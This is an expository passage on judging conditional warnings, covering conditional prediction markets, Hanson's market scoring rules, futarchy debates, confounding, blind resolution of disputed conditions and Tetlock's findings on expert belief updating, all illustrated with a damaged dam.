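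Inverse probability weighting can also correct the overall rate. If the authorities let the condition happen in 10% of the sound cases and 60% of the unsound ones, each tested sound warning counts as ten warnings and each tested unsound warning as 1/0.6, or about 1.67. The four catastrophes among the sound warnings then count as 40 and the 1.5 among the unsound ones as 2.5, which gives 42.5 out of 100. In practice, someone has to estimate how likely the authorities were to go ahead in each case. The correction is also fragile, because one catastrophe more or fewer among the five tested sound warnings moves the estimate by ten percentage points. If the authorities had heeded every sound warning, there would be no tested sound warnings to weight, and the tested record would consist of 30 unsound warnings with a catastrophe rate of 5%.

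## Conditional prediction markets

On a prediction market, people buy and sell contracts that pay out if some event happens, and the price serves as a running forecast. A *conditional* prediction market also refunds trades if the condition is not met, as with the dam ticket, so each trade is a called-off bet.

### One trade, step by step

Suppose an exchange lists the €1 ticket on the dam. The warner, whose estimate is still 40%, buys one for 20 cents from the critic, whose estimate is still 5%. The exchange holds the warner's 20 cents and 80 cents from the critic.

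- If the operators fill the reservoir and the dam fails, the warner collects the €1 and is 80 cents up.
- If they fill it and the dam holds, the critic collects the €1 and is 20 cents up.
- If they never fill it unrepaired, each gets their own money back.

A trader who believes that the dam would fail with probability r if X happened expects to gain P(X) × (r − v) on each ticket bought at price v. Traders therefore want to buy when their r is above the price and sell when it is below, however likely they think X is. If everyone had the same belief, the price would settle at P(C|X). Because beliefs differ, the price is a compromise, closer to the beliefs of those who stake the most.

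An exchange can offer the same bet without refunds. It lists one contract that pays €1 for "filled unrepaired and fails" and another that pays €1 for "filled unrepaired and holds", worth 8 and 12 cents on the warner's figures. Someone who buys 0.6 of a "fails" contract and sells 0.4 of a "holds" contract pays and receives 4.8 cents, so the package costs nothing. It gains 60 cents if the dam fails, loses 40 cents if it holds, and pays nothing if the reservoir stays low. A ticket bought for 40 cents has the same results. If the ticket sold for 50 cents, a trader could sell it, take the package, and make 10 cents whenever the operators filled the reservoir, with no chance of a loss. Such trades keep the ticket's price consistent with the contract prices.

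In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, the economist Robin Hanson applies the same arithmetic to war. Dividing the price of "war and troops move" by the price of "troops move" gives the probability of war if the troops move.

### A market maker that keeps the two questions apart

On an ordinary exchange, a trader can bet only if someone else takes the other side. Hanson (2007), in *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation*, describes an automated market maker, a program that is always available to trade with. It posts a probability for every outcome. Anyone may replace the forecast with their own if they agree to receive the new forecast's score and pay the old one's. Under the logarithmic rule, a trader who changes the probability of the outcome that actually occurs from r to r′ receives b × ln(r′/r), where b sets the size of the stakes.

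Suppose the posted forecast is the warner's, with an 8% chance that the reservoir fills and the dam fails, 12% that it fills and the dam holds, and 80% that it stays low. The critic changes the first two to 1% and 19% and leaves the third at 80%. With b at €100, the critic pays €208 if the dam fails and receives €46 if the reservoir fills and the dam holds. If the reservoir stays low, the critic gets 100 × ln(80/80), which is zero. The critic has therefore made a called-off bet on whether the dam would hold if the reservoir filled, and the posted chance of filling is still 20%.

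This holds for any numbers, because under the logarithmic rule the payment depends only on the probability of the ending that occurred. A trader who wants nothing at stake on "not filled" must therefore leave its probability unchanged. Hanson proves that a bet on C given X never changes the probability of X, or the probability of any further event given each ending, such as a flood in the town below if the dam fails. He also proves that, with three or more possible endings, no other rule has this property. If the program used the Brier score, the critic's bet would lower the posted chance of filling from 20% to about 17.9%, and the next trader would see a forecast about the operators that nobody had made.

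A patron has to pay for this market maker, because traders as a group can win money from it. The cost depends only on the first and last forecasts, since the payments in between cancel out. If the patron believes the opening figures of 8%, 12% and 80%, the expected cost is at most about €64, however many people trade.

### Two early uses

The Iowa Electronic Markets, a real-money exchange that has run since 1988, listed conditional contracts on the 1996 US presidential election. Berg and Rietz (2003), in *Prediction Markets as Decision Support Systems*, call them the only known large-scale set at the time. From 4 February 1996, traders could buy one contract that paid $1 times the Republican share of the two-party vote if Bob Dole became the nominee, and another that paid $1 times the Democratic share if he did. There were similar pairs for Steve Forbes, Phil Gramm and, later, Lamar Alexander.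 These were joint contracts, so a pair became worthless, with no refund, if its candidate lost the nomination. A pair paid exactly $1 if its candidate won the nomination, so its combined price estimated his chance of doing so. For example, if the Dole contracts had cost 27 cents for the Republican share and 33 cents for the Democratic share, Dole would have had an estimated 60% chance of the nomination and a forecast 45% of the two-party vote as nominee.

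Berg and Rietz conclude that the prices showed Dole was a weak candidate, and that Republicans who wanted to win could have used them to choose a stronger one. The party had settled on him by 12 March, five weeks after the contracts opened, and he lost to Bill Clinton in November.

Berg and Rietz report more detailed figures for Colin Powell, using one market on whether anyone would place his name in nomination at the Republican convention and another on who would win the popular vote. From 68 days before Powell announced that he would not run to 68 days after, the two prices had a correlation of −0.60. On the day of the announcement, 8 November 1995, the price of a Clinton victory rose by 4.66 standard deviations. They take this as evidence that Powell would have been a strong opponent. The estimated effect is small, though, with their regression putting Clinton's chance at 45% if Powell's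 name was certain not to be placed in nomination and 41% if it was certain to be. That may understate the difference Powell would have made as the nominee, because a person whose name is placed in nomination can still lose the nomination.

In 2003, traders on an online betting exchange could buy a "Saddam Security", which paid out only if Saddam Hussein lost power. Leigh, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2003), in *What Do Financial Markets Think of War in Iraq?*, treated its price as an estimate of the probability of war and compared it with the price of oil. If the current oil price is an average of the price with a war and the price without one, weighted by the probability of war, then a $1 rise for every ten percentage points of probability implies that the two prices differ by $10. They found roughly this pattern and concluded that war would add about $10 a barrel, and that the increase would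 disappear within about a year and a half.

Leigh and colleagues estimated the war's effect on the stock market from option prices, which also carry information about extreme outcomes. The prices implied a 70% chance that war would cut share prices by up to 15%, a 20% chance of a fall between 15% and 30%, and a 10% chance of a larger one. The Harvard Crimson's *Study Finds Heavy Cost of War* reported their estimate that the prospect of war had taken almost $1.1 trillion off the US stock market since September 2002. For a warning about catastrophe, the spread of outcomes is more useful than the average, because an average fall of about 10% doesn't show the one-in-ten chance of a fall of more than 30%.

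Nobody in this study traded a conditional contract. The estimates assume that the oil price moved with the Saddam Security because of the expected effects of war. But some news could have moved both prices, such as a report that the Iraqi government was threatening its neighbours' oil fields.

### Why unlikely conditions attract little trading

The warner and the critic together tie up one euro per ticket for a year. If a safe bond pays 4% and the exchange pays no interest, they forgo 4 cents of interest between them. The warner expects to gain P(X) × (0.40 − v) and the critic P(X) × (v − 0.05), which adds up to 0.35 × P(X) at any price. If they both put the chance of filling at 20%, the total is 7 cents and there are prices at which both want to trade, but at 2% it is 0.7 cents and there are none. Two people who disagree this sharply will not bet against each other unless the condition has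 a chance of more than about 11%.

Hanson gives another reason in his 2002 talk. A hundred events yield nearly ten thousand conditional questions of the form "this, given that", and few will ever interest two people at the same time. Anyone who leaves an offer open also risks that only a better-informed trader will accept it.

An automated market maker ensures that the warner can trade but gives little incentive to do so. Suppose the posted risk is 5% and the warner moves it to 40%, with b at €100. If the chance of filling is 20%, the warner expects to make about €11, and if it is 2%, about €1.10. Neither sum would justify an afternoon spent studying the spillway. The patron can raise b, but the trader must then be able to cover larger losses. Hanson's *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003) considers letting people use earlier bets as collateral for later ones, which eases the problem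 for frequent traders.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw*, a LessWrong post, discusses markets that an organiser deliberately cancels 99.9% of the time. One remedy proposed in the discussion of the post is to open a thousand markets on different questions and announce that all but one, chosen at random, will be void. Only one market can pay out, so a trader can use the same money in all of them. The post also suggests insurance. To subsidise such a market with $10,000, someone needs to offer about $10 million, because the offer counts only one time in a thousand, but an insurer could provide the $10 million for a little over $10,000.

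This works because the organiser controls the lottery, so exactly one market survives. With warnings, any number of conditions could be met. Out of a thousand warnings whose conditions each have a 2% chance of being met, about 20 would have their conditions met. If the conditions were independent, a trader could safely stake €1 on every warning with €40 in reserve, far less than the full €1,000. But the conditions may not be independent. If a government relaxes its dam inspections everywhere, hundreds of bets could fall due together.

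### Conditional on X, or caused by X

Even if many people trade and the price equals P(C|X) exactly, a decision maker may want a different number, P(C|do(X)), which is the probability of C if somebody brought X about. The causal effect of X is this probability minus the probability of C if somebody prevented X.

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015) illustrates the gap with an imaginary US election between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush. Voters fear a nuclear attack by Kim Jong-un, so they open a market on how the result would affect the risk. Everyone knows that the world is in one of seven equally likely states, that the choice of president doesn't affect the risk in any of them, and that a rebel may overthrow Kim.

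| | Clinton wins | Bush wins |
|---|---|---|
| Kim stays in power | 2 states, 1 with an attack | 2 states, 1 with an attack |
| Kim loses power | 1 state, no attack | 2 states, no attack |
| Probability of an attack given the winner | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| Probability of an attack if somebody imposed the winner | 2/7 | 2/7 |

Traders will correctly price an attack at 33 cents given a Clinton victory and 25 cents given a Bush victory, but voters who treat those prices as advice will choose Bush for no good reason. Kim's survival makes both an attack and a Clinton victory more likely, so the two are correlated although neither affects the other. Statisticians call such a common cause a *confounder*.

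One commenter correctly objected that if voters knew Kim's fate before the election, the gap would disappear. The price would be 50 cents for either candidate with Kim in power and zero with Kim gone. Anders_H replied that the problem arises when people trade before they know. He also considered separate markets for each combination of winner and Kim's fate, which would let anyone calculate the 2/7. But each further yes-or-no confounder doubles the number of markets and makes each market's condition less likely.

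Prices in actual markets can be misread in the same way. In 2022 the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, discussed a play-money market on the war in Ukraine. Its prices implied an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone, and a 5.4% chance if it didn't. Dynomight thought the prices probably reflected mainly the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft clashing. But a declaration would also reveal that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people had supposed, and such leaders might do other dangerous things. The 18% includes both effects, and we can't separate them using the price alone.

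Choosing the dates carefully helps a little to separate causation from correlation. If traders bet on a company's share price two years from now, given that it fires its chief executive next month, a later fall in the price can't have caused the firing, but a hidden common cause could still have produced both. Hanson has proposed election markets whose bets count only if the vote is nearly tied, since the winner is then close to random. A similar bet for the dam would count only if a storm fills the reservoir before the repair crew arrives, although a storm that large would strain the wall in other ways.

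### What a low price means for a warning

The selection that distorts a warner's track record also distorts prices, and can make a sound warning look exaggerated. Suppose the damage to the spillway is equally likely to be deep or shallow. If the operators fill the reservoir unrepaired, the risk of failure is 75% with deep damage and 5% with shallow damage. An engineer who says "fill it without looking and there is a 40% chance that it will fail" is exactly right. But the operators do look. After an inspection, they go ahead in 4% of the deep cases and 36% of the shallow ones, so the chance that they fill the reservoir is 20%, as before. The probability of failure given that they fill it is

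(0.5 × 0.04 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.36 × 0.05) / 0.20 = 0.12.

Informed traders will therefore pay about 12 cents, which will make the critic's 5% look closer than the engineer's estimate. The price is low because the operators usually cancel the inspection only when the dam looks safe. Cancelling it because of the 12-cent price would raise the risk to 40%.

A high price is stronger evidence of danger when the authorities are known to be careful. If the price were 35 cents even though the operators inspect first and tend to stop when they find deep damage, the risk of filling the reservoir without an inspection would be even higher. This inference fails if the operators are careless in general, because the price then also reflects everything else they neglect.

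Hanson accepts that this kind of selection distorts prices, and calls it *decision selection bias*. His Overcoming Bias post *Decision Selection Bias* gives an example in which, because the board knows more than the traders, prices favour keeping a chief executive whom the company would do better to fire. He describes this as a worst case and shows many other patterns in which prices still rank the options correctly. A correct ranking may reassure a board, which only has to choose the better option, but it is less useful for a warning, which is about the size of a risk. For the inspected dam, prices would correctly rank repairing it before filling as safer, but would understate the danger of filling it unrepaired by a factor of more than three.

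### Letting the price decide

If the bias comes from a decision maker who knows more than the traders, one option is to let market prices determine the decision. Hanson proposed "decision markets" in 1999 and later used the name *futarchy* for a form of government in which people vote on what counts as success and the government adopts the policy with the better conditional price.

In *Futarchy's Fundamental Flaw* (2025), Dynomight argues that this doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a bent coin has either a 20% or a 60% chance of landing heads, and you put the overall chance at 40%. A ticket pays $1 for heads, but the seller will first scan the coin and return your money unless heads is more likely than not. The ticket is worth up to 60 cents to you, because the bet stands only if the coin has a 60% chance of heads. A market that has to reach a certain price before the bets stand works like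 a less reliable scanner.

Dynomight's next example shows that prices can also rank the options wrongly. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price and cancel the other market. Coin A is the better choice, but a ticket on coin B is worth more, because you win if other traders discover that B always lands heads, and if they discover that it always lands tails, its price collapses, its market is cancelled and you get your money back.

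Bolton Bailey ran this as a real market and revealed the nature of coin B 24 hours before trading closed. According to Dynomight's account, quoted in Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, everybody knew A had the better chance of heads but still bid B far above it. The prices were correct by the close, because everyone then knew what B was.

Dynomight therefore proposed a version in which the error could last until the end. Every day, a random number has a 1-in-30 chance of closing the markets at once and a 1-in-30 chance of revealing coin B. Closure and discovery are then equally likely to come first. Someone who pays U for a ticket on B breaks even when

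½ × (0.59 − U) + ½ × 0.59 × (1 − U) = 0,

which gives a price of about 74 cents. That is above A's 60 cents, so if the markets close before the discovery, the organiser flips the worse coin.

Hanson agrees that both examples give badly biased prices. He blames the order of events, in which traders set a price, then information arrives, and then somebody decides. He advises announcing the moment of decision, measuring prices just before it, and letting insiders trade so that prices reflect what they know. Where the timing is uncertain, he would hold a market at each possible decision time with three options: flip A, flip B, or wait. A trader in the "flip B now" market cannot count on a later discovery to return the money, so the ticket is worth 59 cents.

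That seems right for an organiser who controls the decision and can choose when to make it. Most people who trade on warnings have no such control. The operators of a dam do not promise to decide at noon on a given day or to stop inspecting beforehand, and they may forbid their staff to bet on a collapse. Often there is no single decision, because the water rises over months while repairs continue. Hanson's remedy also works only if the important information exists by the time of the decision, because traders cannot include undiscovered information in their prices.

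A commenter on Dynomight's post defended conditional markets differently, arguing that a refund protects you only while your own bid isn't about to trigger the bet. You can safely overpay for an option that nobody will choose, but not for one that your money is pushing into first place. On this view, the prices of unlikely options are unreliable, but the choice of the best option is reliable. The 74-cent coin is a counterexample. Traders overpay for coin B even though it is in first place, because a discovery may cancel their bets before the flip. Like Hanson's defence, the commenter's assumes that no further information will arrive. It does help explain why prices on unlikely conditions deserve the least trust, apart from how little money is bet on them.

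### Dynomight's impossibility claim

Dynomight claims to have proved that the organiser cannot get every trader to bid what they believe by changing the payments. Suppose a trader pays x, the final price is y and the result is z. The payment can be any function of the three, as long as the trader gets x back whenever y is below some cut-off. Now take two people who agree about the cases in which the bet stands but disagree about what would have happened in the others. They expect the same payment from any given ticket, so they will offer the same amount for it. But they have different beliefs about how likely the result is overall, so their bids cannot both match their beliefs.

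The argument is sound, and void forecasts have the same weakness, but it doesn't establish that "you can't fix this", because it assumes that every bet below the cut-off is void. If some of those bets went ahead, the two people would expect different payments, and a suitable rule could distinguish between them.

*No, Futarchy Doesn't Have This EDT Flaw* proposes that the decision maker commit to a lottery. (EDT is evidential decision theory, which judges an act by what it is evidence for and not only by what it causes.) With probability 99.9%, all bets are void and the decision maker chooses freely, and may follow the prices. With probability 0.1%, the decision maker picks an option at random and the bets stand. Traders get paid only when the choice was random, so a hidden common cause cannot influence that choice, and the price equals P(C|do(X)). Dynomight had described a version with a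 20-sided die in 2022, and suggested that a funder could run markets on a hundred expensive medical or social trials, fund a random 5% and use the prices to pick others.

Commenters object that these markets lock up money and almost never pay out. This is a real cost, though insurance or a thousand parallel markets would reduce it. Their objection about manipulation is more worrying. A construction firm that profits from early filling could sell failure tickets until the price implied a low risk of failure, and would have to pay for it only one time in a thousand. The reply is that the organiser offers a thousand times the usual subsidy, so the firm's expected loss is the same as in an ordinary market. That holds only if honest traders can also afford bets a thousand times larger, which brings back the problem of locked-up money.

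The commenters also point out that the lottery works only if whoever controls the condition agrees to take part. One wanted to know the chance of winning if Apple sued, but could not make Apple decide by lottery whether to sue. Critics of a company or a government are usually in the same position.

An operator who agrees to randomize the decision must be prepared to bring about the condition. If a lottery decides 0.1% of cases, with an even chance of either option, an authority responsible for 2,000 damaged dams should expect to fill the reservoir behind about one of them without repairs to keep the prices unbiased. Hanson suggests instead that the authority randomly reject perhaps 5% of the changes it would otherwise have accepted. If filling the reservoir is the change, this never creates extra danger, but it improves only the estimate of what happens when the reservoir stays low. He acknowledges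 that the estimate for adopted changes, which is the one a warning concerns, may remain biased.

### Honest prices when the market decides

Randomness also protects against a trader who lies to influence the decision. Suppose a dam board will either fill now or repair first, whichever has the lower price for failure. The posted risks are 10% for filling now and 5% for repairing first. The last trader to act believes the true risks are 40% and 5%. Both markets use the logarithmic market maker with b at €100, and the board refunds all bets on the option it doesn't take.

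If the trader honestly raises the "fill now" figure to 40%, the board repairs the dam, cancels the "fill now" bets and pays the trader nothing. But if the trader also raises the "repair first" figure to 41%, the board fills the reservoir because 40% is lower. The false "repair first" bet is void, and the correction from 10% to 40% earns an expected €31. The trader therefore expects to profit by getting the board to choose an option that the trader thinks is eight times as dangerous. In 2010, the computer scientists Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm proved a general version of this result for decision makers who always take the option with the best price.

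The remedy is to combine the inverse probability weighting that Chen and co-authors developed with a decision rule that gives every option some chance of being chosen. If the board weights payments this way, follows the prices 95% of the time and takes the other option 5% of the time, then honestly correcting the "fill now" figure earns the full €31 in expectation, even though the board will probably repair the dam. Lying about "repair first" costs an expected €35, so the liar ends up about €4 worse off overall. Dynomight's 2022 post describes a similar scheme for bets on whether a blogger would reinstate a banned commenter. If the price is below 25%, the blogger reads the appeal only one time in ten, and the stakes are ten times as large.

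If the trader is right that filling the reservoir carries a 40% risk of losing the dam, a 5% lottery gives the board a 2% chance of losing it. Cutting the lottery to 0.1% reduces that chance to 0.04%, but the board must then multiply payments by a thousand. A trader who corrected the "fill now" figure would owe about €40,500 instead of about €41 if the lottery led the board to fill the reservoir and the dam held.

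## When warner and critic disagree about whether the condition was met

The discussion so far has assumed that people can tell whether the operators filled the reservoir before adequately repairing the spillway, but often they will disagree. Suppose a crew works on the spillway for a month but leaves part of the job undone, and the operators then fill the reservoir. If the dam holds, the critic will say that the engineer's warning was tested and proved wrong. The engineer can answer that the repairs were evidently adequate, so the warning was void. If the dam fails, the engineer will call the repairs inadequate, and the critic will say that they met any reasonable standard and that something else must have caused the failure.

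The engineer and the critic both have a motive to dispute whether the condition was met. On the Brier scores worked out earlier, the critic trails by 0.5425 if the dam fails and the engineer trails by 0.1575 if it holds, so the critic has more than three times as much to gain from a dispute.

### What "adequately" leaves open

Sometimes both sides agree on what the crew did, for example that it replaced 60% of the damaged concrete, and disagree only about whether that is enough, because the threshold is vague. *An Unpredicted Outcome of Our Exchange* (Cato Unbound, 2011), a contribution to an online debate by the journalist Dan Gardner and Philip Tetlock, a psychologist known for his studies of expert forecasting, calls for questions that pass "the clairvoyance test". A question usually counts as passing if someone who could see the whole future could answer it without asking what the words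 meant. The engineer's condition fails this test, because even someone who had watched the entire repair would have to ask what the engineer meant by "adequately".

Asking both sides for a probability at several levels of repair is often better than naming a single threshold in advance. Any single threshold is a little arbitrary, and the engineer presumably doesn't think the risk drops from 40% to nothing when the share of concrete replaced goes from 89% to 90%. The engineer might say 40% with no repairs, 25% with half of the concrete replaced and 8% with nine tenths replaced, and the critic might say 5%, 4% and 2%. If the crew replaces half, the scorer uses 25% and 4%, and nobody has to decide whether the repairs were adequate. These figures also show that the disagreement shrinks as the repairs progress, so a test on a nearly repaired dam would reveal little about who was right.

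In other cases the standard is clear but nobody knows whether the crew met it. For example, the contract might have required 50 cm of new concrete, but no one measured the depth before water covered it. The question passes the clairvoyance test, because a clairvoyant would know the depth, but the people who have to rule on it don't. Better wording can't fix this. Someone has to measure the depth while it is still possible, and the operators, who control access to the site, may prefer not to know. A scorer who always voids unmeasured cases gives the operators a reason not to measure.

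The phrase may also bundle several conditions together. Suppose "adequately repaired" covers ten separate jobs, and the crew has a 90% chance of finishing each one, independently of the others. The crew will finish all ten only 35% of the time, so if the dam fails, the engineer can point to an unfinished job in nearly two cases out of three. Bundling can also help a warner when the dam holds. An engineer who warned about filling the reservoir "quickly, in a wet spring, before adequate repairs" can then say that the filling was slow or the spring was dry. Forecasting every combination is rarely practical, because four yes-or-no conditions already make sixteen combinations. The engineer can instead say beforehand which two or three jobs the risk depends on, and accept that the others don't count.

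Precise wording narrows the question, however. In *Counterfactual History*, his class for the online magazine Edge, Tetlock (2015) says that the questions in a forecasting tournament have to be rigorously resolvable, which makes them small, while the policy debates that people care about are large. He proposes writing clusters of small questions that together bear on a large one. For the dam, a cluster might ask about the depth of the concrete in bay four, the state of the drains, and the date the crew finished. Each question is easy to settle. Deciding whether the answers together amount to "adequately" still takes judgement, but the parties can make that judgement before anything has happened to the dam.

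### When "adequate" means that the dam held

The remaining source of dispute is more serious, because neither measurement nor more careful drafting of the rest of the sentence can settle it. A repair is adequate if it is good enough for its purpose, which here is to stop the dam from failing. Someone can therefore take "adequately repaired" to mean "repaired well enough that the dam doesn't fail". The warning then becomes "If you fill the reservoir with repairs too poor to stop the dam from failing, the dam will fail."

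That is true by definition. On this reading, the condition (X) is that the operators fill the reservoir and the repairs turn out not to keep the dam standing, which is the same event as "filled and fails". "X and C" is then the same event as X, so

P(C|X) = P(X and C) / P(X) = P(X) / P(X) = 1.

Even the critic who thinks the dam is safe must agree that this warning is certain to be true. It predicts nothing, because nothing that happens to the dam could make it false. The engineer's 40% also becomes meaningless, since the probability can only be 100%.

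Few warners would define their terms this way if asked. The circularity usually appears one case at a time, when a warner who has never said what would be adequate accepts each repair as adequate once the dam has held. One way to check for it is to ask the engineer in advance which repairs would be inadequate even if the dam survived the year. If the answer is, for example, "anything that leaves the joints in bay four unsealed", then a dam that holds with those joints unsealed counts against the warning. If the engineer can't name any, the warning is circular. The same question applies to a person who warns that scaling up AI systems "without adequate alignment" will end in disaster.

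Critics can also argue in a circle. If a critic claims that competently repaired dams never fail and treats every failure as proof of incompetence, no failure can count against the claim. The same is true if the critic blames every failure on the weather.

A standard can refer to the danger without referring to the outcome. The engineer could define an adequate repair as one after which an independent board puts the yearly risk of failure below one in ten thousand. The board reports before the water rises and may be wrong, so the dam can hold after an unfavorable report or fail after a favorable one. A circular warning may also contain a real but unstated claim, most likely that the operators' current repair plan won't be enough. The critic can deny that claim, and a scorer can test it if the operators carry out the plan and fill the reservoir.

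### How the outcome can distort the ruling

Most disputes fall somewhere between a clear standard and a circular one. The resolver has some independent evidence about the repairs, but also knows what happened to the dam, and is more inclined to call the repairs inadequate if it is lying in pieces at the bottom of the valley. The size of the resulting error follows from elementary algebra. (It is an application of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, and not a named result in the forecasting literature.)

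Take a spillway that the crew has partly repaired and a reservoir that the operators have filled. Let p be a forecaster's probability that the dam fails. Let a be the chance that the resolver rules the condition met if the dam fails, and b the chance that the resolver rules it met if the dam holds. The void rule charges a forecaster who announces q only when the ruling is "met", so the expected loss is

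L(q) = pa(1 − q)² + (1 − p)bq².

Setting the derivative to zero gives −2pa(1 − q) + 2(1 − p)bq = 0, and therefore

q* = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

This is the probability that the dam fails given that the resolver rules the condition met. It equals p only if a equals b (leaving aside a p of 0% or 100%). The same formula is easier to use with odds:

q*/(1 − q*) = (a/b) × p/(1 − p).

So the resolver's habits multiply the odds of failure by a/b. If the resolver is ten times as likely to rule "met" after a failure as after a success, the odds rise tenfold.

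Suppose that the critic's 5% is right, and that the resolver always rules the condition met after a failure (a = 1) but does so only one time in ten when the dam holds (b = 0.1). The best report is 0.05/(0.05 + 0.095), or about 34%, because the resolver counts all the failures but excludes most of the dams that held as "adequately repaired". The average Brier score on the cases that count is 0.23 for the engineer and 0.31 for the critic, so the engineer scores better despite an estimate eight times too high. If the rulings were blind to the outcome, the engineer would average 0.17 and the critic 0.0475.

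The bias can also run the other way. Suppose the engineer's 40% is right, but the operators' lawyers persuade the resolver in seven failures out of ten that the crew had met the standard (a = 0.3), while nobody disputes the condition when the dam holds (b = 1). The best-scoring report is then 0.12/(0.12 + 0.6), or about 17%. The critic now scores better than the engineer on the tested cases, averaging 0.15 against 0.19, although the engineer was right.

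| | True risk | a | b | Best report | Who scores better |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resolver excuses the dams that held | 5% | 1 | 0.1 | 34% | Engineer (40%) |
| Resolver excuses the dams that failed | 40% | 0.3 | 1 | 17% | Critic (5%) |
| Ruling ignores the outcome | p | any | same as a | p | Whoever is nearer to p |
| Circular condition | any p above zero | 1 | 0 | 100% | Engineer |

It takes less bias to deny the engineer a deserved win than to deny the critic one. The two forecasts break even at 22.5%, so bias changes the winner when it distorts the odds enough to push the best report across that line. If the true risk is 40%, the critic wins once a/b falls below about 0.44, meaning the resolver is more than about 2.3 times as likely to rule "met" when the dam holds as when it fails. If the true risk is 5%, the engineer wins only when the resolver is more than five and a half times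 as likely to rule "met" when the dam fails as when it holds.

A forecaster who believes the dam has a 5% chance of failing may honestly announce 34%, because the question has changed from "Will the dam fail?" to "Will it fail, given that the resolver later says the repairs were inadequate?" The right answer to the second question is 34%. Traders would make the same adjustment, so the refundable ticket would sell for 34 cents.

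If the scorer knew a and b and neither was zero, inverse probability weighting would make p the best report again. But a scorer probably couldn't learn a resolver's a and b without a second, unbiased set of rulings, and it would be better to use those rulings directly.

### Blind resolution

If a equals b, the expected loss is a × [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²], which is the ordinary expected Brier score multiplied by a constant, so the rule is proper again. The simplest way to make a equal b is *blind resolution*, in which the resolver rules without knowing, or without using, whether the dam failed. The resolver may be strict or lenient, or even rule at random. For a given dam with a given repair record, the ruling can't depend on the outcome, so a equals b.

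A reasonable objection is that the outcome is evidence about the repairs, so a resolver who ignores it throws information away. Suppose that half of partly repaired spillways are bad, with a 40% risk of failure, and half are good, with a 2% risk, and that the repair records don't show which are which. If a dam fails, the chance that its spillway was bad rises from 50% to 0.20/0.21, or 95%. If it holds, the chance falls to 0.30/0.79, or 38%.

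If the resolver does use the outcome and rules for whichever answer is more likely, it records every failure as "condition met", because the probability that the condition was met is 95%, and every dam that holds as "condition not met", because the probability is only 38%. Then a is 1 and b is 0, and the best report is 100%. The resolver has reasoned correctly about each dam but still arrived at the circular warning.

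A more careful scorer could weight each case by the probability that the spillway was bad, counting a failure as 0.95 of a test and a success as 0.38. If bad repairs really carry a 40% risk, the best report is then 40%, as it should be. But to calculate those weights, the scorer had to assume the 40% risk, which the engineer claims and the critic denies. If the real figure were the critic's 5%, the same weights would make the best report about 8%. We can learn about the repairs from the outcome only if we already have a view on how dangerous bad repairs are, which is what the test was supposed to establish.

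Blind resolution has a drawback when the records don't reveal which spillways are bad. The resolver will include good ones among the tested cases, so the tested dams will fail at the average rate of 21% instead of 40%. The forecast then correctly reflects the condition as the resolver applies it, which is milder than the one the engineer had in mind. Better records reduce this problem, and if they let a blind resolver identify the bad spillways correctly, the tested dams fail 40% of the time. Across the whole group, a is then 95% and b 38%, but this difference is harmless because it comes from the repairs and not from the resolver's knowledge of the outcome.

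The resolver can rule on the day the operators start filling the reservoir, or a panel can rule later from a file with every mention of the outcome removed. Ruling early is safer, because a panel will probably have heard of a dam that collapsed. The ruling should also use only evidence that would exist whether or not the dam failed. Investigators take a failed dam apart and find unsealed joints, but nobody takes apart a dam that held. Suppose a thorough investigation finds a defect in 90% of partly repaired spillways, and a routine inspection finds a defect in only 10% of them. Then a is 0.9 and b is 0.1 even if every investigator is fair, and the best report for a true risk of 5% is 32%. To correct for this, a scorer can ignore evidence that only a post-mortem could reveal, or examine some of the surviving dams just as thoroughly.

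### What experts do after a failed forecast

There is evidence that experts find reasons to discount forecasts that fail. In a project described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Tetlock collected forecasts from political experts over almost twenty years. *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, a review by Collins, reports that the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years' experience. They rated how likely each of three outcomes was, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position at the next election. Tetlock placed the experts on a scale from *hedgehogs*, who explain most things by one big idea, to *foxes*, who draw on many smaller ideas and doubt them all. He took the names from an essay by Isaiah Berlin.

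Chapter 4 of the book compares how much the experts changed their minds with how much they should have under Bayes' theorem. Steve LeCompte gives the results in *Expert Political Judgment*, a chapter-by-chapter review for investors. When events went against them, hedgehogs made 19% of the prescribed change and foxes made 59%. When events went their way, hedgehogs made 80% of it and foxes made 60%. Some hedgehogs became more confident after being wrong.

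The dam shows what these percentages can do to a belief. Suppose the engineer is 70% confident in their own account of the concrete, which implies a 40% risk, and gives the other 30% to the critic's account, which implies 5%. If the reservoir is filled unrepaired and the dam holds, Bayes' theorem takes the engineer's confidence down to

(0.7 × 0.60) / (0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 60%.

If the dam fails, the engineer's confidence should rise to 95%. An engineer who reacted like the average hedgehog would rise to 90% if the dam failed and drop only to 68% if it held, while one who reacted like the average fox would rise to 85% or drop to 64%. The prescribed changes cancel out on average, because someone who weighs evidence properly can't expect in advance to become more sure of their own view. The fox's changes nearly cancel out too, but the hedgehog's add about four and a half percentage points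 of confidence per test on average, using the engineer's own probabilities. So a hedgehog who issues enough warnings will tend to become certain of the theory behind them, even if the theory does no better than expected.

Tetlock also catalogued the reasons experts gave for not changing their minds, which he calls *belief-system defences*. LeCompte lists seven, and the table applies them to an engineer whose dam has held.

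| Defence | The engineer's version | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| The test was logically flawed | The repairs were adequate, so this was never the case in the warning | The condition |
| An unlikely outside shock intervened | It was the driest year on record | An unstated condition, that the weather would be normal |
| It was a close call | The wall cracked, and a watchman opened the gates just in time | Whether the outcome should count fully against the warning |
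| The forecast was right but the timing was off | The dam will fail next year | The deadline |
| The future is hopelessly unpredictable | Nobody can forecast the behaviour of old concrete | Whether anyone should keep score |
| It was the right mistake to make | Better a needless warning than a drowned town | The cost of the error |
| It was bad luck | A 40% risk means that the dam will usually hold | Nothing |

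"The conditions were not met" belongs in the first two rows. LeCompte doesn't report how often the experts chose each defence, so the list shows that disputing the test is a recognised defence but not that experts favoured it. Hedgehogs relied on the defences more than foxes did.

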